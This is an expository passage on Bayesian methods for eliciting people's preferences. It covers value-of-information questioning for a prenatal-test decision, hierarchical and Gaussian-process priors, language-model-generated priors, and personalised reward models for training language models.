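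| Her choices so far | Chance that she is in the $30 group | Estimated value of an hour | Chance that she takes the fast journey next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $18 | 61% |
| Fast | 74% | $24 | 75% |
| Slow | 12% | $9 | 39% |
| Fast, fast | 89% | $27 | 84% |
| Fast, slow | 28% | $13 | 49% |

One fast choice and one slow choice together leave the estimate below the original $18, because a slow journey is stronger evidence than a fast one. People in the $30 group take the slow journey only 10% of the time, while people in the $6 group take the fast one 32% of the time.

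The $24 figure is an average of two possibilities, weighted by how likely each is for this traveller, and nobody in this population values an hour at that amount. Shrinkage also makes the travellers look more alike than they are, as it does with the estimates for the women on file. After one choice each, the travellers' estimates have a standard deviation of about $7, compared with $12 for their true values.

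The formula also treats μ and Σ as known. If the analyst estimated them from a small sample, the belief about a new person will be too confident. Hierarchical Bayes avoids this by averaging over the population distributions that are plausible given the data.

### When another question is worth asking

If the adviser has to recommend something now, only the mean utilities matter, as was true before the first answer. Two patients with the same posterior means get the same advice, even if the adviser knows one of them well and has hardly questioned the other. The spread of the posterior matters when the adviser is deciding whether to ask another question.

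Grace, another invented woman, faces the simple prenatal choice, with a 0.5% risk that the test causes a miscarriage and a 0.4% chance that the fetus is affected. The adviser already knows that her utility for an affected birth is 0.7, so her expected loss without the test is 0.004 × 0.3 = 0.0012. The test is better for her if her utility for miscarriage is above 0.76. The adviser believes that this utility is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.40 and 1. The mean is 0.70, which gives an expected loss of 0.005 × 0.3 = 0.0015 with the test, so for now the adviser recommends against it.

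The adviser can ask one standard-gamble question, with a fixed probability s of the best outcome. If she prefers the certain miscarriage, her utility for it is above s. The value of information is the expected utility of the best choice after her answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the expected utility of the best choice now:

$$VOI = P(\text{yes})\max_a EU(a\mid\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})\max_a EU(a\mid\text{no}) - \max_a EU(a).$$

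| Is her utility for miscarriage above... | Chance of yes | Mean after yes | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50? | 83% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.60? | 67% | 0.80 | 0.00013 |
| 0.76? | 40% | 0.88 | 0.00024 |
| 0.90? | 17% | 0.95 | 0.00016 |

The first question is worthless because the adviser would recommend skipping the test whatever the answer. A yes raises the mean only to 0.75, which is not enough to change the recommendation. The best question reduces her expected loss by a fifth, from 0.0012 to 0.00096.

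A narrower belief with the same mean leads to the same advice but makes questions less valuable. If we are certain that Grace's utility for miscarriage is between 0.60 and 0.80, the best question is worth 0.00002, a twelfth as much as under the wider belief. If we are certain that it is between 0.65 and 0.75, no question about it can improve the decision.

### The questioning algorithm

Chajewska and colleagues turned this reasoning into a program that switches back and forth between solving the decision problem and asking questions. It repeats four steps:

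1. The program gives each outcome its mean utility under the current belief and finds the best strategy. In the prenatal problem, a strategy specifies which test to have, if any, and whether to end the pregnancy after each possible result.
2. It estimates the expected loss from stopping now. To do this, it draws many complete utility functions from the current belief, finds the best strategy for each, and calculates how much utility a woman with that function would lose by following the current recommendation. The average of these losses is the expected loss.
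3. If the expected loss is below a threshold set in advance, it recommends the current strategy and stops. Otherwise it asks the question with the highest value of information.
4. It removes the utility functions that contradict the woman's answer, rescales the belief, and goes back to the first step.

The expected loss in the second step is also the value of learning the woman's whole utility function before deciding. No series of questions can be worth more than that, so if the belief is right, the threshold limits how much she can expect to lose by stopping early. In Grace's case, the expected loss is 0.00024, and the question about 0.76 removes all of it.

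The program has to check only a few values of s, although s can be any number between 0 and 1. If the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the expected utility of any strategy is a straight line when plotted against the utility of one outcome. Two such lines cross at most once. Suppose the program recommends strategy A after a yes and strategy B after a no, and s is below the point where their lines cross. Women with utilities between s and the crossing point would get A, although B is better for them. Moving s up to the crossing point gives them B without changing the advice to anyone else. The same argument applies in reverse if s is too high. The best value of s is therefore a crossing point, as 0.76 is for Grace.

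Only some crossing points need checking. As s rises, the mean utilities after a yes and after a no both rise, so neither can return to the range where a given strategy is best once it has passed it. Chajewska and colleagues show that if n strategies are each best for some mean utility, at most 2n − 1 values of s matter. They also prove that n can't exceed the number of nodes in the decision tree, although the number of possible strategies grows exponentially with the size of the tree.

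These proofs assume independent utilities. With a joint Gaussian, the means of the other outcomes change in proportion to the utility in question, so the lines stay straight and the method still works. But a yes-or-no answer cuts the Gaussian off at s, after which the relation between the means is no longer linear. The program therefore fits a new Gaussian to the belief about the outcome it just asked about, keeps the old regression lines that connect it to the others, and rebuilds the joint distribution from these. It uses this approximation only to choose questions, and calculates the expected loss from the exact belief.

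The program asks about an outcome only until the answers no longer matter for the decision, whereas an ordinary standard gamble continues to the woman's indifference point. The program may also ask about a different outcome each time. The crossing points depend on the medical risks and her other utilities, so they need not fall near her indifference point, where answers are less reliable. In the prenatal test, the first question was on average 0.41 away from that point, the second 0.21 and the third 0.13.

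### The test on 51 women

Chajewska and colleagues tested the program by five-fold cross-validation. They divided the 51 women on file into five groups, estimated the distribution from four groups, and treated each woman in the remaining group as a new patient. They repeated this until each group had been left out once. They ran the test separately for each possible age of the mother, since age changes the risks. Because there were so few women, they used all 51 utility functions at every age. The ranges in the table show how the results varied across ages.

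| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Fewest and most questions | 2 and 16 | 3 and 16 |
| Average utility loss | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest utility loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

Answering an average of two to four yes-or-no questions takes far less time than a full interview, which lasts more than two hours. Chajewska and colleagues report that the loss was comparable to that of their earlier prototype method at the looser threshold and substantially lower at the stricter one.

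However, the averages hide some bad advice. At the looser threshold, one woman lost 0.28, more than a quarter of the distance between the worst outcome and the best. The stricter threshold required a few more questions but reduced the largest loss to 0.087, which seems worthwhile for a decision this serious.

The program's estimate of the loss started much too high because the prior was broad, then fell towards the true loss as it received more answers. It usually remained an overestimate. Chajewska and colleagues conclude that the program is "safe" in that it doesn't stop too early. This holds for the average woman, but the program did stop too early for the woman who lost 0.28.

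The prior in this test was an uncorrelated Gaussian because there was too little data to estimate anything more complex reliably. An answer about one outcome therefore didn't change the program's estimates for any other. The program needed few questions because few utilities matter much to the decision, and because the prior already included the means and spreads of the earlier women's utilities. The test didn't measure how much correlations would add.

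The program also took the answers of the women on file from their recorded utilities instead of asking them new questions, so no woman contradicted herself. Real patients would make some errors, but the program treats every answer as certain. If Grace wrongly says that her utility for miscarriage is below 0.76, the program permanently rules out her true utility.

### Planning several questions ahead

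The program computes a myopic value of information, which treats each question as if it were the last. Chajewska and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the full value, which accounts for every later combination of questions and answers, is intractable to compute. Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* describes a case in which the myopic value fails completely.

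Six outcomes are arranged in a ring. The person likes two neighbouring outcomes, with utilities of about 0.95, and dislikes the other four, with utilities of about 0.05. Each of the six neighbouring pairs is equally likely to be the pair the person likes. A seventh outcome has a utility of about 0.75. The adviser can choose either the seventh outcome for certain or a 50/50 lottery between any two neighbouring outcomes in the ring.

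- Without any questions, each gamble has an expected utility of 0.35, so the certain outcome is best.
- If the person confirms that one particular outcome is a favourite, two pairs remain possible. The best gamble is now worth 0.725, still just below 0.75.
- If that outcome isn't a favourite, four pairs remain, and the best gamble is worth only 0.50.

No single question changes the recommendation, so the myopic value of every question is zero. But two or three questions in the right order identify the favourite pair, and the gamble on that pair is worth 0.95. In the example, asking a question lowers utility by 0.02. The person needs 2.7 questions on average, so asking them lowers utility by about 0.05, while the answers raise it by 0.20 (ignoring mistaken answers).

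Boutilier writes that the myopic strategy in this case is to recommend the certain outcome without asking any questions. Chajewska and colleagues' stopping rule would not allow that, because the expected loss from stopping is 0.20, far above any sensible threshold. Their program would continue, but it would have no basis for choosing a question because every question has a value of zero.

His alternative treats the interview as a sequence of actions. A question costs some effort and changes the adviser's belief, while a recommendation ends the interview. The value of holding belief P is

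$$V(P) = \max\Big\{\max_d EU(d,P),\;\; \max_q\Big[-c(q)+\gamma\sum_r P(r\mid q)\,V(P_r)\Big]\Big\},$$

where c(q) is the cost of question q, $P_r$ is the belief after answer r, and γ is a discount factor for later rewards. V appears on both sides because each answer leads to another belief, from which the adviser can again either recommend or ask. The interview ends when a recommendation is worth more than any further question, so the adviser doesn't need a separate threshold.

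The model also allows for wrong answers. Suppose people answer incorrectly 3% of the time, and Grace says her utility for miscarriage is above 0.76. If the adviser previously gave this a probability of 40%, her answer raises it to 95.6%. The remaining 4.4% is the probability that she answered incorrectly, and later answers can still correct such a mistake.

These improvements make the calculation much harder. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so Boutilier approximates V with a quadratic function that a computer fits in advance. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, most of the fitting took about three hours on a computer of the time, and the average error was about 2.5% of the utility scale. Choosing a question during the interview took a few hundredths of a second. The fitted function also covers many starting beliefs, so an adviser who obtains a better population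 prior doesn't have to repeat the fitting.

The belief also becomes harder to track with each fallible answer, because the answer splits every component into two, one on either side of s. A single component can become 1,024 after ten answers, so the program discards components with little weight.

Boutilier's results are preliminary, as he says. The program generally asked few questions, but it often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions because the quadratic approximation was too crude. An adviser has to weigh the risk that a myopic program misses a useful series of questions against the errors of an approximate plan. The ring example was designed to make the myopic rule fail, and the prenatal results suggest that some real decisions are easier than that.

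### A prior that depends on who the person is

The methods so far give every new person the same prior, but an adviser often knows something about the person, such as their age or where they live. In *Gaussian Process Preference Elicitation* (2010), Bonilla, Guo and Sanner use such facts to give each person a different prior. Their contribution is to learn which previous users are relevant to the new one. They write that earlier Bayesian methods had ignored previous users' data, but Chajewska and colleagues had already used the prenatal database.

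A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. In this case the function is f(t, x), the utility that a person with characteristics t gets from an item with characteristics x. Before seeing any data, Bonilla and colleagues give every utility a mean of zero and set the covariances to

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big[f(t,x),\,f(t',x')\big] = \kappa_t(t,t')\,\kappa_x(x,x').$$

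The first factor measures how similar the two people are, and the second measures how similar the two items are. Suppose each utility has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the two people have a similarity of 0.8, and the two items have a similarity of 0.5. If we learn that the first person's utility for the first item is 1, the second person's expected utility rises from 0 to 0.8 for that item and to 0.4 for the second item. If the similarity between the two people is close to zero, the second person's estimates hardly change.

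The similarity of two people falls as the differences between their characteristics grow, and each characteristic has its own scale. If region matters a lot for taste and gender hardly at all, even a small difference in region should reduce the similarity, while a difference in gender should not. Bonilla and colleagues choose the scales that make earlier people's choices most probable. During an interview, they add each of the new person's answers to the data and update the utilities, but they don't re-estimate the scales because that would take too long.

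Their questions ask which of two items the person prefers, because people find such comparisons easier than gambles. The probability that a person prefers x to x′ is

$$P(x \succ x') = \Phi\Big(\frac{f(t,x)-f(t,x')}{\sigma}\Big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the size of the error. This resembles the logit but assumes normal errors. After a comparison the belief is no longer exactly Gaussian, so the program replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same peak and the same curvature there.

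To choose a question, the program first calculates each item's expected improvement over the current best item, counting only the cases where it is better. If an item's mean utility is 0.1 below the best and its standard deviation is 0.5, the expected improvement is 0.15. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it is only 0.008. The program then picks the comparison whose answer is expected to most increase the largest of these expected improvements. This heuristic favours questions about items that might be very good. It differs from the value of information in Grace's example, which measured how much an answer would improve the recommendation itself.

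Bonilla and colleagues tested the method with 5,000 people in Japan who had each ranked ten types of sushi. They described each person by 85 numbers covering gender, age and region, and each type of sushi by 15 numbers covering style, heaviness, price and how often people eat it. Food preferences in Japan vary strongly by region, so this was a promising case for the method. They used ten-fold cross-validation but learned from only 50 people at a time, partly to save computation and also to show that a small sample could be enough.

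Bonilla and colleagues' method recommended better sushi than two alternatives, even after only a few questions. One alternative used value of information with a separate Gaussian for each item and no data from other people. The other compared the current best item with the one whose utility was most uncertain. Bonilla and colleagues plot the average loss, scaled by the utility of each person's favourite.

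Their own method did significantly worse with default scales than with learned ones, so learning how to measure similarity between people and between items contributed to the result.

The comparison omits the most obvious baseline, a single population prior for everyone. Neither of the two alternatives used other people's data, so a program that started from the average popularity of each type of sushi might also have beaten them. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the advantage came from knowing a person's age and region and how much from knowing which sushi most people like.

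## How much does the prior help, and how many past people does it take?

The sushi study by Bonilla and colleagues did not include a comparison with a single population prior for everyone. Arcanjo and colleagues made that comparison on seven public sets of choices. From each set they drew 100 people at random as newcomers and fitted a hierarchical model to everyone else's choices. They set aside three of each newcomer's choices, revealed the others to the program one at a time, and recorded after each one how well the program predicted the three. They repeated this with five random orderings of each newcomer's choices. They used the same Bayesian updating with every prior, so any difference in the results comes from the prior.

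The London dataset records real trips, with estimates of the time and cost of the other ways of travelling. The other six datasets are surveys of hypothetical choices. The table shows the share of choices that each prior predicted correctly before the program had any of the newcomer's choices.

| Choices | Options | People on file | Uninformed prior | Past people | Past people and characteristics |
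|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London trips | 4 | 1,304 | 21.6% | 71.1% | 78.3% |
| Swiss intercity travel | 2–3 | 1,191 | 25.8% | 68.5% | 70.3% |
| Cars, United States | 3 | 384 | 33.6% | 64.0% | 64.1% |
| Cars, China | 3 | 448 | 36.3% | 50.5% | 50.1% |
| Electric or petrol car | 2 | 983 | 48.5% | 65.8% | 66.0% |
| Beer | 3 | 1,291 | 35.1% | 46.1% | 54.0% |
| Credit cards | 2 | 946 | 51.0% | 74.1% | 74.5% |

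Past people's choices raised accuracy on every data set, by 11 points for beer and by almost 50 for London trips. But the uninformed prior is a very weak baseline. It gives every taste coefficient a mean of zero, so a newcomer is as likely to prefer high prices as low ones. Part of each gain in the table therefore comes from learning obvious facts, such as that people prefer low prices. On the two travel data sets, the uninformed prior did worse than guessing, which would score 25% in London and 35% in Switzerland. Under this prior, an option with extreme attributes, such as a very long walk, has either a very high or a very low utility. It is the best option in nearly half of all cases, while the moderate options share the other half, so the program predicts that people will take the long walk.

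### Characteristics and past purchases

The last column adds what the records contain about each person, such as age and income. These characteristics z shift the mean of the prior and leave its covariance alone:

$$\beta_i \sim N(\mu + \Delta^T z_i,\; \Sigma).$$

Personal characteristics raised accuracy by 7 or 8 points for London trips and beer, by 2 for Swiss travel, and by less than half a point, if at all, for the rest. The London records include driving licences, household cars and free travel passes, which affect a person's travel options and what they cost. The beer survey asked how often people buy beer, which type and at what price, so its characteristics partly summarise past purchases. The credit-card file has only age, gender and income. But the American car survey also recorded detailed characteristics, including daily mileage, access to charging and attitudes to status, and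 these added only 0.1 points. With only 284 people left to learn from, Arcanjo and colleagues used a tight prior to keep the estimated effects small, which may have shrunk some real ones too.

Characteristics help only as far as they explain differences in taste. If they account for 10% of the variance in a coefficient, people with identical characteristics still differ by 95% of the original standard deviation. A small shift in the mean may also leave every prediction unchanged. In the earlier travel example, half of travellers value an hour at $6 and half at $30, and 61% take the fast journey. Suppose half of them are high earners, and 60% of the high earners but only 40% of the others belong to the $30 group. The chance of taking the fast journey is then 67% for high earners and 55% for the others. Both are above half, so the program still predicts the fast journey for everyone and is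 right 61% of the time. If the program sees one earlier choice instead of income, the chance is 75% for people who took the fast journey before and 39% for those who took the slow one. It now predicts the slow journey for the second group, and its accuracy rises to 70%.

Marketing researchers found the same contrast in shops. Rossi, McCulloch and Allenby (1996), in *The Value of Purchase History Data in Target Marketing*, used a hierarchical choice model to decide which households should get which coupons. If a blanket coupon, which goes to everyone, gained $100 in extra revenue, coupons based on a single observed purchase would gain $150, and those based on even rather short purchase histories would gain $250.

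They calculated these gains with the same demand model that had chosen the coupons, so any error in the model could make the coupons look more profitable than they were. Smith, Seiler and Aggarwal avoided this problem in *Optimal Price Targeting* (2021). They fitted many models to 15 months of mayonnaise purchases and had each model choose, for every household, between a regular price of $4.79 and a discounted price of $3.00. To estimate profit over the next seven months, they used only the shopping trips on which a household faced the price chosen for it, and gave more weight to trips at the rarer price. At one chain, shoppers saw the regular price on 83% of visits, so a visit at the discounted price counted about five times as much as one at the regular price.

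Purchase histories again raised profits a great deal, while demographics raised them little. This was true even though Smith and colleagues used more demographic variables than Rossi and colleagues and let them affect demand more flexibly. Several machine-learning models given only demographics earned less than the blanket coupon. Hierarchical models earned 13% to 16.7% more than the blanket coupon, whereas machine-learning methods ranged from 30.7% less to 14.9% more, depending on the data they received. The best machine-learning methods were statistically indistinguishable from the hierarchical models.

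The same households appear in both periods, so these profits measure the value of a household's own history, not how well the models would do on a new household. The population distribution still matters because the histories are short. Rossi and Allenby (2003) write in *Bayesian Statistics and Marketing* that a household rarely has more than 20 recorded purchases in a product category. Many households never buy some of the brands. If a household never buys a brand, the best fit to its record alone is an infinitely strong dislike of that brand, and the prior keeps the estimate finite.

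Smith and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how well a model predicted purchases and how much profit its prices earned. A model can improve its predictions for households that would get the same price anyway. So the accuracies in the table above are an uncertain guide to how much the recommendations would improve.

### Asking a language model instead

When a product or service is new and has no past customers, Arcanjo and colleagues ask a language model to describe a new customer's trade-offs. For Swiss travel, they might describe a woman aged 39 to 54 who commutes second class and pays her own fare, and ask how many francs she would pay to save an hour. If the answer is 30 francs and each franc lowers utility by 1, each minute lowers it by 0.5. The actual rates and fees are disguised in the credit-card data, so there the model rates each feature from −100 to 100. The converted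 answers become the mean of a normal prior. After rescaling, every coefficient has a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with the others, so the prior's covariance doesn't come from the language model.

To measure how much this prior helps, the researchers fitted the hierarchical model, with characteristics, to random surveys of 2 to 400 people and looked for the survey size at which it overtook the language model. They compared the two on accuracy and log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a program gave to the option the person chose. A probability of 90% scores 0.11, 50% scores 0.69 and 1% scores 4.6, so log-loss heavily penalises confident mistakes.

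| Choices | Accuracy, task description only | Accuracy, with characteristics | Worth in people, log-loss | Worth in people, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London trips | 46.8% | 61.9% | 18 | under 6 |
| Swiss intercity travel | 55.8% | 62.5% | 10 | 6 |
| Cars, United States | 56.5% | 52.3% | 7 | under 2 |
| Cars, China | 44.6% | 43.6% | 6 | 3 |
| Electric or petrol car | 55.9% | 53.5% | 18 | under 3 |
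| Beer | 40.6% | 48.2% | 38 | 65 |
| Credit cards | 65.9% | 62.7% | 12 | 4 |

With people's personal characteristics included, the language model's prior beat the uninformed one by 5 to 40 points. In accuracy, it was worth about 65 surveyed people on the beer data, though that estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 19 to 432. On the other data sets it was worth no more than about six. The characteristics helped the language model on the same three data sets where they helped the hierarchical model most. On the credit card data they significantly reduced the language model's accuracy, perhaps because it inferred more from age and income than they reveal.

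A few people are enough to overtake the language model because an average is easy to estimate. If the analyst knew N people's coefficients exactly, using their average to predict a newcomer's coefficient would give a mean squared error of

$$\tau^2\Big(1+\frac{1}{N}\Big),$$

where τ is the standard deviation between people. With ten people, the error is only 10% larger than with a perfectly known population mean. Real surveys need somewhat more people, since a handful of choices reveals each person's coefficients only roughly.

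Very small surveys can also fail outright. The fitting program rejected London samples in which at least one of the four ways to travel went unchosen, and some of the models it did fit to a few people were badly overconfident. The exchange rate can therefore make a poor prior look useful. For Chinese car buyers, the language model's prior was "worth" about six people even though its log-loss was worse than the uninformed prior's, because models fitted to fewer people did even worse.

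The main tests used Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model with freely available weights. Seven other models with 8 to 31 billion parameters had similar accuracy on the three data sets used to test them, except for one that produced implausibly large sums of money. These tests don't show how the largest current models would perform. The data sets are public, so a language model's training data may have included them or articles about them. If so, the model's knowledge would be less useful for a new product.

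### Once the newcomer starts choosing

The advantage of a good prior fades quickly as a person's choices are observed. On London trips, electric cars and beer, the uninformed prior caught up with the language model's prior in accuracy after one choice, though not in log-loss. The hierarchical model stayed ahead of both, but by much less than at the start. In London, it led the uninformed prior by almost 50 percentage points before any trips were observed. After three trips, it was right 83.9% of the time, compared with 81.1% for the language model's prior and roughly the same for the uninformed prior. For American car buyers, the hierarchical model's lead over the language model's prior fell from 12 points to 5 after 12 choices.

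To find out what the hierarchical model does better, Arcanjo and colleagues swapped the covariances of the two priors but kept their means. Before any choices were observed, using the hierarchical model's covariance changed the language model's accuracy by at most 2 points on any data set, so the initial accuracy gap comes from the means.

Once a person had made some choices, the covariance mattered more. On credit cards, the language model's prior reached 70.9% accuracy after 11 choices. Swapping in the other covariance raised this to 77.5%, almost as high as the complete hierarchical model's 77.9%. For beer, the same swap raised accuracy after five choices from 73.6% to 78.4%. In London, it raised accuracy after three trips from 81.1% to 83.3%, but log-loss worsened from 0.64 to 0.72.

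The covariance determines how much each belief should change after a surprising choice. Suppose a customer unexpectedly picks a car that is one unit cheaper and of a particular brand. If the standard deviation between people is 0.2 for price sensitivity and 2 for liking the brand, the variances are 0.04 and 4. If the two are uncorrelated, about 99% of the adjustment should go to the brand coefficient. The language model's prior gives both coefficients the same uncertainty, so the adjustment is split evenly and learning what the customer wants takes longer.

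This suggests combining a language model's mean with a covariance from a small survey. Measured by log-loss, the combination beat the survey's own model only for the smallest samples, such as 10 people for electric cars and up to 15 for beer. With 25 or more people, the survey's own mean was as good or better on every data set.

The researchers also gave the newcomer's choices directly to the language model and asked it to predict the next ones, without a choice model. This was never significantly better than updating a prior, and it fell as much as 17 points behind as choices accumulated. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) describes a possible reason. In a very simple task with noiseless rewards, where one try shows how good an option is, changing only the options' names could turn a language model's choices from nearly the best possible to nearly the worst. Bayes' rule limits how long a mistaken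 expectation can last if the prior is wide enough.

### Sixteen times too narrow

Arcanjo and colleagues set the width of the prior themselves because the language model's estimates of uncertainty were poor. When they asked the model for a plausible range around each quantity, they had to widen the ranges about 16-fold before the program learned from choices as fast as it did with their fixed width. They tested this only on the Swiss data.

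The shrinkage formula shows how serious such a mistake is. Suppose utilities have a standard deviation of 1 between people, and the error in each answer also has a standard deviation of 1. One answer should then count for half of the estimate. If the adviser instead assumes that the standard deviation between people is 1/16, the answer counts for 1/257, or 0.4%. The person would have to give 256 independent answers before their answers counted as much as the prior.

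On the Swiss data, the unwidened ranges were more accurate at the start than the fixed width, at 66.5% against 62.5%. But after six choices, their log-loss had fallen only from 0.88 to 0.84, while with the fixed width it fell from 0.85 to 0.62. Asking the model eight times and using the spread of its answers had a similar effect. Repeated answers vary because the model samples its words at random, so their spread is weak evidence of how travellers differ.

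### When the invented customers are wrong

Alamdari, Cao and Wilson (2024), in *Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge*, had a language model play the part of customers and trained a recommender on the simulated choices before it received any real ones. The recommender was a contextual bandit, a program that learns from people's reactions to its own recommendations. They found that this initial training reduced its early mistakes.

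Bayley, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Jump Start or False Start?*, tested when the head start makes the recommender worse. They used surveys in which Americans chose between two vaccines, two would-be immigrants or three holiday destinations. They dropped one of the two rejected destinations at random, so the recommender always had two options. They counted how often it picked the option the person had rejected. The table shows how much 10,000 invented choices reduced these mistakes compared with starting from nothing.

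| Language model | Vaccines | Immigrants | Destinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.5% | 0.5% | 3.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.5% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 10.6% | −1.4% | 0.8% |
| Qwen 3 | 7.1% | 0.2% | −2.5% |

The benefit depended more on the subject than on the model. All four models helped with vaccines, and none had a detectable effect on the choice between immigrants, where every 95% interval includes zero. Qwen 3 did harm with destinations, where its intervals at 1,000 and 3,000 invented choices exclude zero and its interval at 10,000 just reaches zero. A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo from about nine months earlier gave larger benefits on all three subjects.

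Bayley and colleagues then deliberately reversed some of the vaccine choices GPT-4o had invented. Reversing 30% of them shrank the reduction in mistakes from 11.5% to 7.5%, and reversing 40% shrank it to 3.0%. With 50% reversed, the recommender made 7.8% more mistakes than one that started from nothing, and with 70% reversed it made 32.4% more. When there were only 1,000 invented choices, reversing 70% of them increased mistakes by only 7.9%.

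Reversing 50% of the choices at random leaves no information in them, so the recommender should do no worse than one without a head start. It does worse because it treats 10,000 random choices as evidence, and so learns too slowly from real people. A prior that is 16 times too narrow has the same fault.

Replacing choices with random ones, instead of reversing them, never made the head start clearly harmful in the vaccine test. This is only limited reassurance, because with two options a random replacement matches the original half the time. Replacing 70% of the choices therefore reverses only about 35% of them, and deliberately reversing that many was also harmless.

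Bayley and colleagues combine the error in the starting estimate and the confidence behind it in one number:

$$B_0 = \sqrt{(\theta_0-\theta^*)^T A_0\,(\theta_0-\theta^*)}.$$

Here $\theta_0$ contains the weights learned from invented choices, $\theta^*$ contains the true weights, and $A_0$ grows with the amount of invented data. With a single weight, an error of 0.1 after 100 invented choices gives a value of about 1, and the same error after 10,000 gives about 10. Within each of the three subjects, ranking the four language models by this value gave the same order as ranking them by how much they helped.

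They suggest developing a quick check of this kind to catch harmful priors before anyone uses them. But they had to estimate $\theta^*$ from the full surveys, which a designer who turns to a language model because they have no records would lack. Any check would require some real choices. If the designer can get them from 25 people, Arcanjo and colleagues' results suggest using those choices to estimate the prior's mean directly.

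## How are such priors learned for users of language models?

Companies that train language models collect many choices by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. They use these choices to fit a reward model, a neural network that gives every answer a score, and then adjust the language model until its answers score highly. The score serves as a utility function, and the choices are usually modeled with a two-option logit, known in this field as the Bradley-Terry model. Because the score is the same for everyone, the model treats any disagreement between raters as noise.

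### One score for people who disagree

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a single score learns when raters want different things. With unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, it ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers:

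$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|-1}\sum_{b\neq a} p(a,b).$$

This is because, at the best fit, the total wins the model predicts for an answer must equal its actual total. An answer's predicted wins rise with its score, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score.

Suppose an assistant can give a short, a medium or a long answer to some question, and its users fall into three groups with these utilities:

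| | Share of users | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried users | 40% | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Thorough users | 35% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Moderate users | 25% | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Borda count | | 0.400 | 0.625 | 0.475 |
| Mean utility | | 0.880 | 0.605 | 0.575 |

60% of users prefer the medium answer to the short one, and 65% prefer it to the long one, so its Borda count is 0.625. The reward model ranks the short answer last, even though it has the highest mean utility because hurried users get almost nothing from the other two answers and everyone else finds it acceptable.

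The mean utilities assume that the three groups' scales are comparable, the same problem we had with Carla and Dina. If we rescaled each group's utilities to run from 0 to 1, the long answer would have the highest mean, at 0.475. The same users therefore have three different best answers, depending on how we combine their preferences. A company that fits a single score is using the Borda count, probably without knowing it.

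Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

More data would not solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by mean utility from anonymous comparisons, because a comparison doesn't show how strong a preference is. If hurried users valued the medium answer at 0.9 instead of 0.1, it would have the highest mean utility, but every comparison would come out the same. (Fox and colleagues prove that choices can reveal the distribution of tastes, but they avoid this problem by assuming logit errors, which make how often people choose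 an option show how much they like it.) The two rankings agree if utilities vary independently and in the same way around the mean of every answer, which is unlikely when some answers divide people and others don't.

They propose estimating a distribution of scores for each answer. They tested this on comparisons that Anthropic collected, in which raters judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick chatbots. Ranking answers by the bottom 1% of their score distributions cut that share to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

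These distributions show where people disagree, but they can't serve as a population prior because the method estimates the spread of scores separately for each answer and ignores correlations between answers. Learning that a user chose the short answer to one question therefore gives no information about what that user would like next.

### Shared scores and personal weights

Reward factorisation gives each user u a personal score for an answer y to a prompt x, made from shared parts:

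$$r_u(x,y) = w_u \cdot \phi(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y).$$

Each function $\phi_k$ scores some quality of an answer, and the weights $w_u$ describe how much the user cares about each quality. Suppose one function scores detail and another scores warmth. A detailed, cold answer scores 2 for detail and 0 for warmth, and a brief, friendly one scores 0 and 1. A user with weights of 0.8 for detail and 0.2 for warmth prefers the detailed answer, by 1.6 to 0.2. A user with those weights swapped prefers the friendly one, by 0.8 to 0.4.

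This is the choice model that economists use for travellers, with $w_u$ as the taste coefficients. Travel surveys record prices and times, but nobody has recorded the qualities of the answers, so a neural network has to learn the functions φ from the same comparisons used to estimate the weights. An adviser then needs to estimate only a few weights for each new user, instead of a whole reward model.

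Learning the $\phi_k$ and the weights together creates an ambiguity, because doubling every $\phi_k$ and halving every weight leaves all predictions unchanged. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by penalising large weights. It uses a similar penalty, $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, when estimating a new user's weights from 10 to 20 comparisons.

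That penalty is equivalent to a normal prior with mean zero and the same variance for every weight, much like the uninformed prior that Arcanjo and colleagues tested. The new user benefits from the functions learned from earlier people's choices, but not from the distribution of those people's weights.

### From a few comparisons to a belief about the user

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan et al., 2024) introduced a method that uses a prior over users. Each user has a hidden vector z, and the score r(x, y, z) depends on it. Another neural network, the encoder, takes several comparisons C by one user and returns a mean and a standard deviation for each element of z. These define a Gaussian belief q(z | C) about the user.

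The program trains the encoder and the reward model together to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid C)}\big[\log P(\text{choices}\mid z)\big] \;-\; D_{KL}\big(q(z\mid C)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The expectation is high when the belief predicts the user's choices well. The subtracted term measures how far the belief is from the prior p(z), so the encoder learns to move the belief only as far as the comparisons justify. This approximates Bayes' rule. The heavy computation happens during training, after which a new user's comparisons need only one pass through the encoder.

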